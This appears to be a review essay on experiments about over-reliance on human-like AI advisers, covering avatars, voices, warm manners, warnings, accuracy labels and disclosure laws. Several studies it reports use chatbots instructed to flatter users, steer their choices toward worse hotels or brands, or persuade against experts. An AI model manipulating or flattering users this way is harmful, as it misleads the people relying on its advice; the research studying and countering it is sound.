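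The two results may therefore not conflict. If a picture raised the rate at which people followed advice by five points, that would be consistent with Pak and colleagues' finding, but a trial the size of Kopka and colleagues' would usually fail to detect it. The tasks differed too. Kopka and colleagues' participants saw one case and one screen of advice, with no chance to enter symptoms, and so many of them deferred to the advice that a photo could have raised the number only slightly.

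The app contradicted participants' first answers, but its advice was wrong for only some of them. An expert panel had judged that the man, who had athlete's foot, could treat it himself. The app told participants who had initially said the same to send him for care, which was wrong but harmlessly cautious. It told those who had first wanted him to seek care that he could manage at home, which was right. Most people switched in both cases, so the trial does contain over-reliance, but of a kind that would lead to a needless appointment.

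A photo may have little effect because it barely makes a program seem more human, as Reani and colleagues found with their financial chatbot. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley report that simple human-like cues did not make an automated agent seem human or improve trust in it (*Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*).

In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants in Japan made 50 predictions in one of three areas: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. After a first guess, each person read advice from a panel of three AIs and could change their answer. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases, and the study kept track of when the advice was right or wrong. One version of the panel was plain,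 and in the other each AI had a photo of a face, a name and a conversational tone.

The figures below cover only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the panel's majority.

| Task | Gave up a right answer for the panel's wrong one: plain panel | Human-like panel | Switched to the panel's right answer: plain panel | Human-like panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 62% | 57% | 65% | 64% |
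| Reoffending | 32% | 26% | 43% | 46% |
| Dating | 42% | 44% | 48% | 55% |

None of these differences is significant. In two of the three tasks, people with the human-like panel gave up slightly fewer right answers, so the results don't consistently point towards harm. But only about 30 people did each task with each panel, and their scores varied enough that the true difference in over-reliance could be 16 to 20 points higher or lower than the table shows. Tsuchiya and Baba also recruited the human-like groups separately and compared them with people from their earlier study, which is less reliable than randomly assigning everyone at the same time.

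Whether the panel members agreed with each other mattered far more than their faces. When all three plain AIs backed the same wrong answer on income, people abandoned a right answer 79% of the time, compared with 40% when one AI dissented. The gap was also over 30 percentage points on each of the other two tasks. One participant with the human-like panel did react to a character, complaining that "the third agent, William, felt a bit pushy".

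### Faces and bodies that move

A moving figure is closer to an avatar on a video call. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used robots in a simulated drone attack. Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had.

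A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had described itself as fallible. It agreed or disagreed at random, but participants could not discover this because nobody told them which answers were right.

In the first experiment, 135 people interacted with either a life-sized robot in the room or a projection of it. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer 58.3% of the time. Overall, 72.1% of their first answers were right, but after a disagreement only 53.8% of their answers were right. The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference, though Holbrook and colleagues cite an older experiment by Bainbridge and others in which people were more willing to throw books in the bin when the robot asking them to was in the room.

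The second experiment, online with 423 people, comes closer to isolating a face. It compared three robots:

| Robot | How often people changed their answer when it disagreed |
|---|---|
| Human-like face and body, which spoke, gestured and reacted | 67.9% |
| Machine with a camera, which spoke the same words | 68.9% |
| The same machine, which gave its verdicts as text | 65.1% |

The human-like robot and the talking machine gave the same verbal responses, so comparing them isolates the effect of the face, body and gestures. The comparison found no effect. Each group faced more than 800 disagreements. A rough calculation that treats those as independent puts the true difference between about 5 points lower and 3 points higher for the human-like robot. The real range is somewhat wider, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, but it is still much narrower than Kopka and colleagues'.

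Holbrook and colleagues call the gap between the human-like robot and the silent machine modest but worth attention when lives are at stake. They find an effect of human-likeness using a statistical model that also includes the occasions when the robot agreed. The raw gap of 2.8 points is less convincing, because by the same rough calculation the true gap could be anywhere from −2 to 7 points. If the gap is real, speech explains it at least as well as a face does.

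The human-like robot was also a weak test of human-likeness. Participants rated it 2.61 out of 5 for how human it seemed, and rated the talking machine, a box with a camera, 2.54. Because they found the robot only about as human as the machine, the experiment can't show what a convincing human face would do.

People seem to have deferred to all three because they thought them competent. They rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, and those who thought the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often. This fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people took more advice from ChatGPT when they thought it was intelligent. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that appearance might matter more in social judgements, such as reading someone's intentions, because a human-like machine might seem better suited to them. Advice about a divorce may involve more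 of this kind of judgement than advice about a tax return.

The thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords* reports two experiments in which participants watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement containing misleading details. They believed that a robot had prepared the statement. The robot looked human, mechanical or like a blend of the two. Its appearance did not affect how far the false details misled participants, even when the experimenter drew attention to how much they trusted the robot. An almost-human face may make people uneasy without making them less likely to be misled. However, participants only read the statement, so they did not hear the robot speak or see it react.

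In *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*, de Souza Cardoso, Schwandt and colleagues (2026) gave 21 people a headset and three minutes to switch off a beeping, vibrating device. Two realistic avatars of the same actor stood in the room, one a detailed 3D character and the other made from camera recordings of the actor's body. The avatars gave conflicting instructions about which box to open, which cable to pull and where to reconnect it, and people could choose which avatar to follow.

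Participants rated both figures 4.5 out of 7 for ability, and their overall trust in the two did not differ significantly. Few followed the same figure throughout, and the rest switched between them or tried to obey both. When the instructions conflicted, participants followed the one they heard first 65% of the time, so the order of the instructions apparently mattered more than how the figure had been made.

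Both sets of instructions worked, so nobody could make a mistake by trusting the wrong avatar. The experiment therefore measured which face people preferred, not whether they over-relied on either. It was also very small, and de Souza Cardoso and colleagues calculate that it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was fairly large, about 0.64 standard deviations or more.

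### What happens after a mistake

All of these advisers were as reliable at the end as at the beginning. In *Almost human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) instead made the advice gradually worse. In their three experiments, people received recommendations from a computer, an avatar or a human. Trust in the human-like advisers fell less as the errors increased, which de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience. The effect was larger when people were more uncertain.

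Kopka and colleagues also report that people trusted the human-like adviser less than the plain one while the advice was still highly reliable. They trusted it more only later, because trust in it fell less steeply. Suppose a client at first follows 85 out of 100 recommendations from an avatar and 90 from a text chatbot. After a run of errors, those figures might be 65 and 50. An experiment with a single piece of advice would measure only the initial difference, so researchers could conclude that the face made people more careful.

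Trust that falls slowly after a mistake is helpful when the mistake was a fluke, but harmful when the adviser has got worse, for example because a company has put a cheaper model behind the same avatar. The plain computer's users were better protected in that case because they adjusted their trust sooner.

Behaviour may matter more than looks. When de Visser and colleagues had the advisers try to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared. Holbrook and colleagues cite a finding that a robot that made an obvious error and then reacted with human-like emotion in its face and voice seemed more trustworthy than a neutral robot that had made no error. Text chatbots already apologise readily, so people may forgive their errors to some extent even without a face.

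Kopka and colleagues cite a second study that found trust resilience, but not every attempt to repeat the result has succeeded.

For a face to slow the loss of trust after a mistake, the client must also notice the mistake. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments with conversational AI in which people learned to discount a bad adviser only when they were told the right answers. Without that feedback, trust did not fall, and a model that had been wrong on every previous question was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

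Most clients of a medical or legal adviser get no such feedback either. Trust resilience is more likely to be a danger when users can see that the advice was wrong, as with a budgeting avatar whose forecasts keep missing. The woman with the sore calf has no earlier errors to learn from, and the first one could kill her.

### A human-like voice, and advice that agrees

Researchers can test a talking avatar's voice without its picture. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, November 2026) asked 81 people to diagnose patients from short descriptions. For each patient, they chose one of three conditions, rated their confidence, heard an AI either confirm or contradict their choice, and then chose again. In half the cases the AI had an expressive voice with audible breaths and hesitations, and in the other half it had a flat, low-pitched one. The words were the same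 in both voices.

People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Whether the AI's voice was human-like or flat made no significant difference. The published coefficients imply that a typical participant contradicted by the AI would switch about 45% of the time with the human-like voice and 42% with the flat one.

That estimate is imprecise. Each voice contradicted people only 162 times, so a gap of ten points in either direction would be hard to exclude. The study's formal test of whether the effect of being contradicted differed between the voices was even less precise. The ratio of the two effects could be anything from 0.34 to 39, mainly because only four people's answers changed after the AI agreed with them. The evidence on confidence is firmer, and the effect of agreement on it differed between the voices by at most about a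 third of a point on a seven-point scale.

Participants rated the expressive voice as more human, warmer and more trustworthy, but no more competent. We would expect this combination of higher trust ratings and unchanged choices if people follow advice mainly because the adviser seems to know the subject. But both voices still sounded fairly artificial to participants, and a more natural one might have more effect. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dubiel and others in which the quality of a synthetic voice influenced which of the same options people chose.

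This study did not define a correct answer for any case, because its authors had no medical training and had written the cases themselves. It therefore measured how readily people gave way to the AI, not how often they gave way to an error. A study that counts only changes of mind would also miss most of the cases in which people kept their diagnosis after the AI agreed with it.

Wrong advice can be dangerous when it agrees with what someone already believes. People's confidence rose by almost one point out of seven when the AI agreed with them and barely fell when it contradicted them. The woman on the video call may have suspected a strained muscle before she rang. If so, the avatar confirmed her mistake and gave her a reason to stop worrying. A face that made this reassurance more convincing would do harm without causing anyone to change their answer.

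### A warm manner

A lifelike adviser usually has a friendly manner, and there is some evidence that people agree more with wrong answers from a friendly adviser. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions with a text chatbot beside each one. The chatbot was wrong on half of them. For example, it told some participants that the Anopheles mosquito was the single man-eating animal responsible for the most deaths, when the right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India.

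Half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used one that gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and openings such as "Amazing question!" All participants could search the web or consult another AI.

The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one. If half of people would agree with the neutral chatbot's mistake, about two-thirds would agree with the warm one's, though the true figure could be as low as 52% or as high as 80%. The estimate comes from a model that adjusts for trust, confidence and web browsing, all of which Yazan and colleagues measured after people had encountered the chatbot. Warmth might have affected those too, so adjusting for them could distort the estimate of its effect in either direction.

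Yazan and colleagues describe the result as warmth increasing over-reliance. Warmth raised agreement with right answers almost as much as with wrong ones, with odds about 1.9 times as high, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Together, the two tests suggest that warmth made people agree more in general, and they don't show that it works only on errors.

It also didn't significantly lower the number of questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong. This is possible because each question had three wrong options, so someone who would have picked the wrong animal anyway could pick the chatbot's wrong animal without lowering their score. For a patient, though, swapping one wrong diagnosis for another could do harm, because some wrong diagnoses are far more dangerous than others.

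Letting participants check the advice did not solve the problem. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The choice seemed to depend far more on the person than on the question, and warmth had no significant effect on it. A company can't assume that clients who can easily search the web will do so for the answers that need checking.

Richer presentation can have the same general effect as warmth. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how much of an AI's advice people saw broken down by type of information. The AI was right 75% of the time. With the plainest interface, people followed 67.8% of its right advice and 56.2% of its wrong advice. With a richer one, they followed 77.4% of the right advice and 64.6% of the wrong advice. They relied on the AI more but were no better at spotting its mistakes.

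With an AI that accurate, the extra reliance led to more right decisions. If the same rates held for a less accurate AI, the richer interface would reduce the number of right decisions if the AI was right less than about 47% of the time. That study didn't use a face, but the same arithmetic would apply to a face that made people agree more with both right and wrong advice.

A second experiment makes the warmth result less certain. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK to decide whether an imaginary city should fund the safety budget that experts recommended for its flood barriers. The participants then talked to an AI that argued against the experts. Afterwards, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it, and giving the AI a warm manner made no detectable difference.

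Warmth even weakened the AI's argument when the AI did not tailor its explanations to the listener's job or hobbies. In that case, the warm version lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than the neutral version did. Perhaps the praise and emojis looked like salesmanship, as persuasion-knowledge theory would suggest, or made the AI seem less competent. The budget had no correct answer, so a change of mind was not necessarily an error. But if warmth reliably increased reliance, we would expect some sign of it here.

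The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. The quiz had factual answers and a small payment for getting them right, while the budget was imaginary, so participants had nothing to gain or lose. A client asking about a real illness or real savings has more to lose than either group. Yazan and colleagues' first paper cites a closer case, a study by Takayanagi and others in which an AI financial adviser's extroverted personality was enough to make people trust it more, even though its guidance was worse.

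### The missing experiment

Researchers have tested most of the features of a lifelike AI professional, but not together, so the combined null results don't show that a live avatar is safe. Most of these cues barely made the adviser seem human, whereas nearly half of Griffin's callers believed they were talking to a person. A cue too weak to change what people think of the adviser is unlikely to change what they do with its advice, so its null result is little evidence about a stronger cue. Speaking avatars did influence people's choices in Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn's shopping experiment, even with stylised still pictures.

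Even so, the missing experiment may show a smaller effect than people fear. In almost every study here, a large share of people followed wrong advice from an adviser with no face, which leaves fewer people for a face to mislead.

A client can argue with a live avatar, unlike a photo or a recorded video. This might protect her, since a wrong answer should be harder to defend than a right one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, true claims were more persuasive than false ones in live conversation, but only when the person was already confident of the true answer. Someone who calls a doctor because she doesn't know what is wrong with her leg would not have that protection.

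## Labels, warnings and rules against posing as a professional

A company can leave its avatar unchanged and tell callers that it is an AI, that it can be wrong, or how often it is wrong. Simply saying that the adviser is an AI seems to change little. General warnings can lower trust without changing what people decide. Accuracy figures and well-timed warnings have changed people's choices, but researchers tested them on advice without a face.

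### Saying that the adviser is an AI

Disclosure corrects a mistaken belief about what the adviser is. Someone who takes the avatar in the white coat for a real doctor may assume that he has a licence and could lose it over a bad mistake. Nearly half of Griffin's callers took it for a human, so disclosure should make people like them rely on the avatar less.

But the label doesn't show how often the adviser is right. An AI that is right 95 times in 100 would carry the same label as one that is right 40 times. Disclosure could even increase reliance, because some people think machines are more objective than humans. If some callers become warier and others less wary, average reliance may hardly change.

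*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on 2,610 people who had been in a real dispute. Each person discussed the dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on trust, on how right people thought they had been, or on their willingness to make amends.

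Most participants presumably already knew they were typing to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the banner. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a label would work on a face that people might mistake for a human. In the dental experiment, where one avatar was nearly photorealistic, disclosure made people less willing to return to the dentist but had no clear effect on their willingness to follow the instructions.

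Two other groups saw stronger banners, which warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These lowered trust by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but did not significantly change how right people felt or whether they meant to make amends. The paper's title slightly overstates this result, because the stronger banners could have reduced people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.2 standard deviations, as large as any measured effect on trust.

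One explanation from Ibrahim and colleagues is that a label affects what people consciously think of the AI, while flattery may work by making them feel understood and cared for. None of the banners weakened that feeling. This is worrying for avatars, because their nods and sympathetic looks are meant to produce the same feeling. The woman with the sore calf might read the banner, think a little less of the doctor and still feel reassured.

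A spoken disclosure also ends quickly, while a banner stays on the screen. An avatar can say "I'm an AI" once and then behave like a person for the rest of the conversation. If it says so in a warm voice, the disclosure may even make the avatar seem more honest.

### General warnings

Chatbots commonly carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes" to prompt people to check the answer, but it can only work if they notice it. In Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues' *AI talking science*, 508 people in Germany read a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be poor. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers.

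Fifty-five percent of participants failed a question checking whether they had taken in what they were told about the data. Excluding them did not change the result, so inattention is only part of the explanation. People's existing attitude to chatbots was linked far more strongly to their trust than the disclaimer was. The sunscreen information was also correct, so if the disclaimer had worked, it would have made people doubt a sound answer.

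A spoken disclaimer would be harder to miss than small print, but an avatar on a video call always replies live, which might weaken the disclaimer's effect. In a second experiment, Greussing and colleagues showed 1,059 people the same information either all at once or gradually, as in a live chat. They expected the live version to seem less objective, but participants found it more objective. The researchers suggest that an immediate reply seems to people to leave less time for making up something misleading.

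Longer warnings do lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a set of cards about the risks of language models. Each card described a risk and gave an example of a bad answer to a health question. Participants who saw the cards had to say how important each risk was and write a short reflection. All 500 participants then viewed the same five conversations about health.

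Trust in AI for health information averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who had seen the cards and 3.13 among those who had seen only the disclaimer. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general cards did. The cards did not make people more confident about when to use a language model: confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

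Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a corrective for over-trust. That may be right, since among people who saw no cards, trust was highest in those who understood language models least, and the cards lowered trust most among people with little understanding. However, nobody had checked the accuracy of the answers in the five conversations, so we can't tell whether a trust rating of 3.13 was too high or 2.73 too low. The experiment also didn't record whether anyone would have followed a particular piece of advice, and few people who are worried about a symptom will work through a set of cards first.

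A much shorter warning reduced how far an AI shifted people's political opinions in Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Some people first read a one-paragraph warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. Without the warning, opinions moved about 8 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this movement by about 48% when the researchers averaged the percentage reductions, or by about 2 points when they averaged the reductions in points.

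The warning reduced the AI's influence but did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general, whereas the label in the other experiment reduced trust without a detectable change in influence. A company that tests its warnings only by asking customers how much they trust the avatar could therefore easily choose the wrong warning.

The political warning may have worked because it described how an AI misleads people. Someone who knows she is hearing one side of an argument about housing can think of the other side herself, but a patient usually can't work out what a diagnosis has left out. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

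Some participants also learned which way the AI would argue, but this made no significant further difference. So there is little reason to think the investors in Greubel and colleagues' study would have resisted the bank's chatbot much better if they had known which fund the bank preferred.

Every AI in the political experiment had instructions to persuade, so the warning was always justified. Nobody tested how the warning would affect people given good advice. In the fund experiment, good advice from the neutral chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund from 63.7% to 87.2%, and bad advice lowered it to 34.4%. If a warning halved the chatbot's influence in both directions, the share would be about 75% after good advice and 49% after bad. About 15 more people in 100 would choose the better fund after bad advice, but about 12 fewer would after good advice, so the warning would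 help overall only if the chatbot promoted the worse fund more than about 45% of the time.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which high-school students solved maths puzzles with help from ChatGPT. A short lesson about AI did not significantly reduce how often the students accepted wrong suggestions, but they ignored more of the correct ones.

### Showing how accurate the adviser is

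Over-trust depends on how accurate people believe an adviser is, so showing them an accuracy figure should reduce their reliance on a poor adviser but not on a good one.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts of a 1950s American game show. In each transcript, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and participants had to work out who was telling the truth. Participants judged five transcripts alone, then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it. The AI was right in one, two or three of the five, and half the participants learned how many.

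| How often the AI was right | Switched to the AI's guess: accuracy hidden | Accuracy shown | Change from own initial accuracy: accuracy hidden | Accuracy shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | About +10 points | About +10 points |

People who did not know the AI's accuracy relied on all three versions about equally. On average, they expected it to be right 60% of the time. Showing people the AI's actual accuracy therefore made little difference when it was that accurate, but reduced reliance when it was less accurate than they expected. Companies should want this pattern, which none of the general warnings has produced.

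The benefit was modest, though. With the worst adviser, both groups finished with about the same accuracy (26% with the figure hidden, 25% with it shown). The group that did not see the figure had started about six points higher, so it had more right answers to lose. Even people who knew the AI was right only 20% of the time, worse than picking a contestant at random, switched to its guess in 14% of cases.

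The figure also described exactly the five transcripts in front of them, whereas a figure on a medical avatar would be an average over other people's questions. The avatar's figure could also measure the wrong skill. Llama 3 was far better at naming conditions than at choosing the right action, so a company could truthfully advertise the higher figure for diagnosis, and would have a reason to, even to callers who need to know whether to go to hospital.

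Bhattacharya and colleagues deliberately gave their AI no human features because they thought these might inflate trust, so we can't tell from their result whether a number would still work beside a face. Rezlescu and colleagues' investment game gives some reason for hope, because a trustworthy-looking face mattered much less once people could see how a partner had behaved before.

A more detailed label would list what the AI is good and bad at. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) tested several ways for an AI helper to explain itself. When the helper was right, people's willingness to follow it increased most if it also assessed its own strengths and weaknesses. But people were more likely to follow the helper when it was wrong but overconfident, and its self-assessment did not significantly protect them. A confident mistake in a subject listed as a strength would be especially hard to catch.

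### Warnings during the conversation

Users may forget a warning given at the start of a call by the time they need it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, instead put a cartoon dog beside a text chat. Separate software read each message and made the dog bark when the chatbot seemed to be manipulating the user, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. The dog then asked a question to make the user think again.

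The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot instructed to steer them at ten points. Participants without the dog accepted 71.7% of the steered suggestions, while those with a warning they could dismiss accepted 53.7%. The clearest case was a choice between two real hotels, where the chatbot praised the lower-rated, more expensive one. Half of the participants without the dog chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those with the dismissable warning.

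Other versions reduced compliance less. Lessons about manipulation before the chat brought it down to about 60%, and a warning that people had to answer in writing brought it to 63%. Neither result differed significantly from the result with no dog. Each group had only 30 people, so we can't be sure that the dismissable warning works better than the others.

People who saw the dismissable warning resisted manipulation more, but they did not report more awareness of it afterwards. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message. If the effect is real, the warning may protect callers even when they don't understand the trick, although they may not be able to spot it later without the dog.

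Apart from the hotel, it is unclear how many of the steered suggestions were bad. The suggestion that came with the chatbot's flattery, for instance, might have been sensible. The dog also gave false alarms. In the group with dismissable warnings, it raised about 13 alerts in 28 messages, and about four of them came where the researchers had planned no manipulation. Compliance could have fallen by the same amount if the dog had made people doubt every suggestion.

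On a video call, the caller would have to read the warning while the avatar keeps talking, whereas someone reading text can stop at a warning and then go back. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings more often when the warnings interrupted a task than when they came at a quieter moment. Software could delay the warning until the avatar pauses, but by then the caller may already have made up her mind.

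A diagnosis can be wrong without being manipulative, which is a harder problem. The man in the white coat did not flatter the woman or try to sell her anything. The software would have to recognise the signs of a clot to catch his mistake. Software that could reliably catch such errors would be better used to correct the advice before the avatar gave it.

### What the law requires of a face, a coat or a title

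Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the rule is meant to help people recognise AI and to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. Because of the exception for obvious cases, the duty matters most for realistic avatars such as Griffin, which would clearly need a label even if a talking cat might not.

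The same article requires organisations to disclose deepfakes. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, writing about a draft of the Commission's guidelines, notes that this applies to content resembling a real person even if nobody meant to deceive. A hospital that makes a double of one of its surgeons would have to label it even if the surgeon agreed.

It was less clear whether the rule covers an invented doctor who resembles nobody in particular. The final guidelines extend the definition to "plausibly existing subjects", according to a summary by the European Outdoor Group, a trade association, and that seems to include such a doctor. But the guidelines are not binding, and another law firm, William Fry, points out that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

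Article 50 also requires companies to mark generated content so that software can recognise it. A later law delayed some of these duties until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. These marks may help a video platform detect an avatar, but a caller can't see them.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from using terms, letters or phrases that imply a licensed human health professional is giving the advice. A company that captions its avatar "Dr" or puts "MD" after the avatar's name risks breaking this law, and the boards that license health professionals can act against the company. The wording does not clearly cover a white coat, because a coat is not a term, letter or phrase. The law also applies only to health care, so it does not cover an avatar that gives tax advice.

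China has required visible labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. On a video, the label must appear in the opening frame and near the player. The requirement applies to generated faces regardless of what the figure is wearing.

| Rule | Lifelike face | White coat | Professional title |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Allowed if people know it is AI | Not addressed | Not addressed |
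| California, AB 489 | Not addressed | Unclear | Banned if it implies a licensed human health professional |
| China, labelling rules | Allowed with a visible label | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Other laws may still apply where this table has gaps, such as national rules on who may call themselves a doctor or a lawyer. But these three impose the same duties on an avatar no matter how accurate its advice is.

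Consumer law sometimes restricts claims that an AI performs as well as a professional. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order, in 2025, barred the company from making such claims without evidence. If regulators treated an avatar's white coat or barrister's wig as the same kind of claim, a company would have to show that the avatar's advice was as good as a doctor's or barrister's.

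It is uncertain how much a ban on titles would protect people. Greussing and colleagues' second experiment gives a rough idea of how much a title might add to trust. Given the same information, participants rated the source's trustworthiness 5.64 out of 7 when it was a scientist with the title of professor and 5.11 when it was a chatbot. The difference includes any preference for humans over machines, so the title alone probably has a smaller effect. If a company drops the title but keeps the coat and the serious manner, callers may still assume that the AI has it.

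### Impersonated doctors and financial advisers

Criminals have already used fake professionals in videos. In 2023, California's financial regulator acted against Maxpread Technologies, an investment scheme whose supposed chief executive was an AI-generated avatar reading a script. That same year, the BBC reported on an advertisement that used a deepfake of Martin Lewis, a well-known British consumer finance journalist, to recommend an investment without his involvement.

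Scammers have impersonated doctors too. The BMJ reported in 2024 that they were selling health products with deepfakes of British television doctors, including Hilary Jones and Michael Mosley. In December 2025 the fact-checking charity Full Fact described videos in which David Taylor-Robinson, a University of Liverpool professor who specialises in children's health, seemed to recommend supplements for the menopause.

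These cases show that fraudsters think a familiar or professional face is worth faking. But nobody knows how many people would have bought the same supplement from a written advertisement, so we can't tell how much the face increased sales. The videos were also recorded, whereas a live avatar could answer a sceptical question, which might win over people who would have ignored a recording.

Labelling rules do little against such videos. Fraudsters already face worse penalties than a fine for a missing label, and adding the label would spoil the fraud. Many of them work from another country. They can use software that adds no hidden marks, or try to strip the marks out.

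Honest labelling may make an unlabelled fake more convincing. Suppose that, of 100 videos of doctors, 60 show real people, 30 show honest avatars and 10 are frauds. Without labels, a viewer who knows these numbers would give any video a 60% chance of showing a real person. Once the honest avatars are labelled, 60 of the 70 unlabelled videos show real people, so the chance for an unlabelled video rises to 86%. But frauds now make up 14% of the unlabelled videos, up from 10%.

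A patient who is unsure about a doctor in a video can look up the name in a public register. That can expose an invented doctor but not a clone of a real one, because the name is real and the licence is valid. To rule out a clone, she would have to contact the doctor's clinic through a number that did not come from the video.

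## Changing the avatar and the conversation

Companies could also make the avatar look less like a doctor, or program it to express uncertainty or ask callers what they think before it answers. People followed fewer of a text-based AI's wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty. No known experiment has tested any of these changes using an avatar with a lifelike face that sometimes gave wrong advice.

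### Making the adviser look less human

Milford, Herger and colleagues argue in *Promoting xenomorphic patient-facing AIs* (2025) that AIs that talk to patients should look like aliens. The avatar they suggest, which patients would be unlikely to mistake for a licensed doctor, has a large head, four arms, three eyes, no nose, scaly skin, and a voice that is fluent but plainly not human.

Their main concern is the relationship between doctor and patient, not over-reliance. They think healing depends on a relationship between two human beings, which a machine imitating a doctor could weaken but never replace. An alien avatar would also avoid the uncanny valley and carry less of the gender and racial bias that comes with a human face. They compare it to a therapy dog, which patients can love without mistaking it for medical staff. They hope patients will trust the alien, so they do not propose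 it as a way to make anyone more careful.

Experiments with non-human characters give little reason to expect people to be more careful with advice from them. Students rated a virtual cat more competent than a human-looking doctor, and a beluga whale influenced shoppers about as much as human avatars did. Milford and colleagues accept that people will see a human-like mind in the alien, as they do in animals.

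If the alien did put people off, they would probably follow less of its advice, right or wrong. Milford and colleagues themselves raise a similar problem when they discuss letting patients design a human-like AI doctor, and wonder how many would follow the advice of one dressed as a clown. In the dental experiment, viewers who knew nothing about AI were less willing to follow sound aftercare instructions from a cartoon avatar than from a realistic one.

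Some people also need an adviser that talks. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) describes a 2016 study by Bickmore and others of people with low health literacy, who have trouble finding and understanding health information. With a conversational search tool, they found clinical trials online, which they had been unable to do before. This supports using conversation more than using a face, but someone who reads poorly may need at least a voice. The same people may also find it hardest to notice when the adviser is wrong.

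A company could take the smaller step of removing the avatar's white coat. This would remove a sign of expertise that is unrelated to the avatar's accuracy, while keeping the face for callers who find it helpful.

### Admitting doubt in words

An adviser can give callers a reason to hesitate over a particular answer without becoming less human-like. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 US adults, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight. They could also look things up elsewhere.

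In two of the groups, half the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with an expression of doubt. One group saw first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but". People who saw first-person doubt got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the AI's answers without expressions of doubt. People who saw impersonal doubt got 67.9% right, but that improvement could be due to chance.

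People with no AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%. The AI was wrong half the time, and it seems to have discouraged people from looking further. About 93% of answers from people without the AI drew on their own internet search, compared with 19% of answers from people who had the AI and saw no expression of uncertainty from it.

Kim and colleagues also looked at right and wrong answers separately. The questions were yes-or-no, so when the AI was wrong, anyone who also got the question wrong had given the same answer as the AI.

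| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt on any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, doubtful answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, doubtful answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Doubt reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, even though it was added at random and so gave no clue about which answers were wrong. It probably did this by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't, and a search is more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one. If the woman with the sore calf searched for calf pain after a flight, she would soon find blood clots listed as a possible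 cause.

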